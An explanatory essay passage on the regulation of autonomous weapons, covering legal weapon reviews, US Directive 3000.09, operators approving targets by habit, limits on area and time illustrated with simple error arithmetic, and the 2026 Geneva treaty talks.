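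The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that attacks any radar whose signal it recognises, without anyone approving the particular target. The army instead limits where it flies, how long it flies and which types of signal it attacks. This works fairly well because civilians don't own air-defence radars. But the basic Harpy detects only the signal, not its surroundings, so it would also attack a radar truck parked beside a clinic. Arkin's governor would at least check whether its records showed a clinic there. The Harpy and a weapon with Arkin's governor are both implicit ethical agents at most on Moor's scale.

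More capable weapons are still rare. Activists say armies have used drones that strike targets independently in a few conflict zones, but there has been no widespread rollout, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Edwards (2026) points out in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that many of the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East only help a person find or hit a target. That may change soon, since the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, Stanciuc reported.

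### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its armed forces carry out similar reviews. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target at all. They study the test results and the instructions for use.

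A weapon can pass the review even though someone could use it to commit a crime, just as a rifle can. The review therefore leaves proportionality to the commander who plans each attack. The law doesn't specify how often a weapon may mistake a bus for a troop carrier, so the reviewers also have to make their own moral judgement. If tests show that it does so once in 200 times, they have to decide whether that is acceptable and in which settings.

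This judgement can fail because the state that wants the weapon also reviews it, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result. A review, like a test, also covers only one version of the software, so somebody has to decide which updates require a new review.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense revised it in January 2023, and a department official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

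The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its summary of the 2023 text, the Department of Defense adds that the weapon must perform reliably under realistic conditions and that its users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. AI weapons must also meet the ethical principles that DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to measure. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.

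Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. DefenseScoop (2023) lists the exemptions, which cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against objects such as missiles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects. A Phalanx defending its own ship would therefore be exempt from the senior review, but a new weapon like the Harpy or a robot that hunted people inside a building would need it. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

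The directive does not ban any of these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and buying them, and that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The largest ambiguity is the word "appropriate", which the 2023 version still does not explain, as the Arms Control Association noted. The think tank CNAS (2023) said that the phrase containing this word has been central to the US position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

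American officials deliberately left the word "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called it a flexible term and explained that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. An officer who launches a Harpy can exercise judgement about the area, the time and the type of target, even though nobody controls which radar it hits. Many supporters of a treaty prefer "meaningful human control" because it suggests that people must keep some influence over the weapon while it operates. But "meaningful" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", so states could agree on either term and still disagree about whether the Harpy meets it.

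So the directive leaves senior officials to judge how much human involvement is enough. They may misjudge this because they are in a hurry or because they work for the department that wants the weapon. The pressure increased on 5 June 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the department, Gallego (2026) doubted that it had properly analysed the risks to American troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

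### When people approve by habit

Many armies promise that a person will approve each attack. A weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous by the usual definition, so this limit removes the autonomy instead of regulating it. The operator has to judge whether the target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. In other cases, the weapon can fire by itself while an operator watches and may stop it, so the operator has to make the same judgments in less time.

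In March 2003, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

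A crew with more time can still approve targets by habit. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. According to the magazine's sources, the officers mostly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the program's choices were wrong. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes, but if the report is right, their approval added very little scrutiny.

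Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An officer who studies every one and catches 80% of the errors will approve 20 wrong attacks. If the officer studies only one in ten and approves the rest unread, 92 wrong attacks will get through. But studying every recommendation may be impossible at the pace the army wants. Reviewing all 1,000 takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, at 20 minutes each.

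The habit may not be laziness, since an officer who has found nothing wrong with the last 50 recommendations has some reason to expect that the next one is right too. Airports face a similar problem with staff who watch X-ray screens and almost never see a gun, so some airports insert false images of weapons to test them. An army could mix in recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many its officers reject. This would measure attention quite well, but it would not show whether officers accept too many civilian deaths when the recommendation is accurate.

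### Restricting targets, places and times

An army can also make the operator's task easier by sending the weapon only where mistakes are unlikely. Return to the weapon that hunts military trucks. Let *c* be the number of civilian vehicles it meets per square kilometre each hour, *A* the area in square kilometres, *T* the time in hours and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for military ones. If it has enough ammunition, the number of civilian vehicles it attacks by mistake will average

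*c* × *A* × *T* × *f*.

With one civilian vehicle per square kilometre each hour and an error rate of 1%, a weapon that searches 200 square kilometres for six hours will attack an average of 12 civilian vehicles. If it searches 20 square kilometres for one hour, it will attack an average of 0.2, or one in every five missions. The software is the same in both cases, so the whole reduction comes from the limits on area and time. An officer can set these limits, which is also why Wood thinks they keep the commander in control.

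The officer still has to decide whether 0.2 expected mistakes is acceptable, and how much it matters if the weapon misses military trucks outside the smaller area. The estimate of *c* can also be badly wrong. If the officer counted traffic on a Tuesday and launches on market day, there may be ten times as many civilian vehicles, which raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.2 to 2. Time limits help because conditions have less time to change before the weapon stops. Limits on target type help less when the enemy has taken over civilian lorries, because the sensors may not be able to reliably tell those lorries from the ones civilians still use.

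### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The ICRC wants to turn limits like these into a treaty. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could still use other autonomous weapons, but only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. The rules would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

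In August, the ICRC (2026) set out what it considered the critical elements of a binding treaty. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) also calls for rules made by states. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, supports the same two bans, and his version covers weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The phrase "in practice" matters when makers advertise a weapon for use against vehicles but its heat sensor also responds to a group of people around a fire.

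The ban on targeting people has a practical basis, since people gain and lose legal protection much faster than tanks do. It is a weaker answer to the objection that killing by machine is disrespectful, because a machine that attacks a tank kills the crew in the same way. The effect of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how much understanding of a weapon it requires. Requiring complete understanding would probably rule out any weapon that recognises targets with a neural network, while a weak requirement might rule out nothing. In 2022, China proposed banning only weapons with a set of features that included being impossible to switch off, which hardly any army would want.

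Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a binding treaty that guarantees human control over force. It counts 130 countries in favour of a treaty and more than 70 that are ready to negotiate one. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, says only about a dozen are opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Several of these opponents are among the countries most likely to build the weapons, so a treaty could achieve less than the level of support suggests.

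Edwards describes a working paper of 4 November 2026 in which the American government set out its objections to a treaty. The government argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. It also argues that states can adopt and update optional rules more quickly than a treaty, which would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. Finally, it claims that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians.

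Some of this is persuasive. The Harpy probably does endanger fewer civilians than bombing every site where a radar might be, and a treaty that specified sensors would soon be out of date. But a treaty could limit targets and places instead of technologies. Optional rules are weakest when an army would gain from breaking them, and a government that can quickly update its own rules can also loosen them.

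### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States had a chance to start negotiating in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

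The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. Stanciuc, citing Politico and NPR, reported that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week, and kept out observers, including the European Union. The talks continued informally. The United States asked for five more years of work on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and optional parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding.

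At 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, with government experts due to report in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be legally binding, so the experts could propose either a treaty or a set of guidelines. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty had softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

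The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it less favourably, ABC News reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The second description seems more accurate because, although the states have agreed to write something, which is more than they had agreed before, any of them can still block it in 2028.

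Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, although China, Russia and the United States did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also leave once they thought they needed the weapons.

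### Using both

Limits of this kind mostly do not conflict with programmed ethics. An officer can send the truck-hunting weapon to a small area for an hour, and a governor on board can still block an attack near a hospital that the officer overlooked. Suppose stricter software cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The expected number of civilian vehicles attacked on each mission is then:

| Area and time | Ordinary software | Stricter software |
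|---|---|---|
| 200 square kilometres for six hours | 12 | 1.2 |
| 20 square kilometres for one hour | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Arkin's proposal and the ICRC's conflict over weapons that attack people. The ICRC's proposed ban would rule out using autonomous robots to clear buildings and counter snipers, two of the tasks for which Arkin thought they might be suitable. The ban would apply however well the robots' ethical governor worked. Arkin could object that it would prevent robots that behave better than soldiers from saving lives they might otherwise save. Supporters of the ban can answer that nobody has yet shown that such robots behave better, and that states could amend the treaty if someone did.

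A more likely conflict is that armies will treat good software as a reason to relax the other limits. The American working paper already uses the benefits of autonomy to argue against new prohibitions. In the table, an army that adopts the stricter software and keeps the small area attacks an average of one civilian vehicle per 50 missions. If it trusts the software enough to search the large area instead, it attacks an average of 60 per 50 missions, six times as many as with the ordinary software in the small area.
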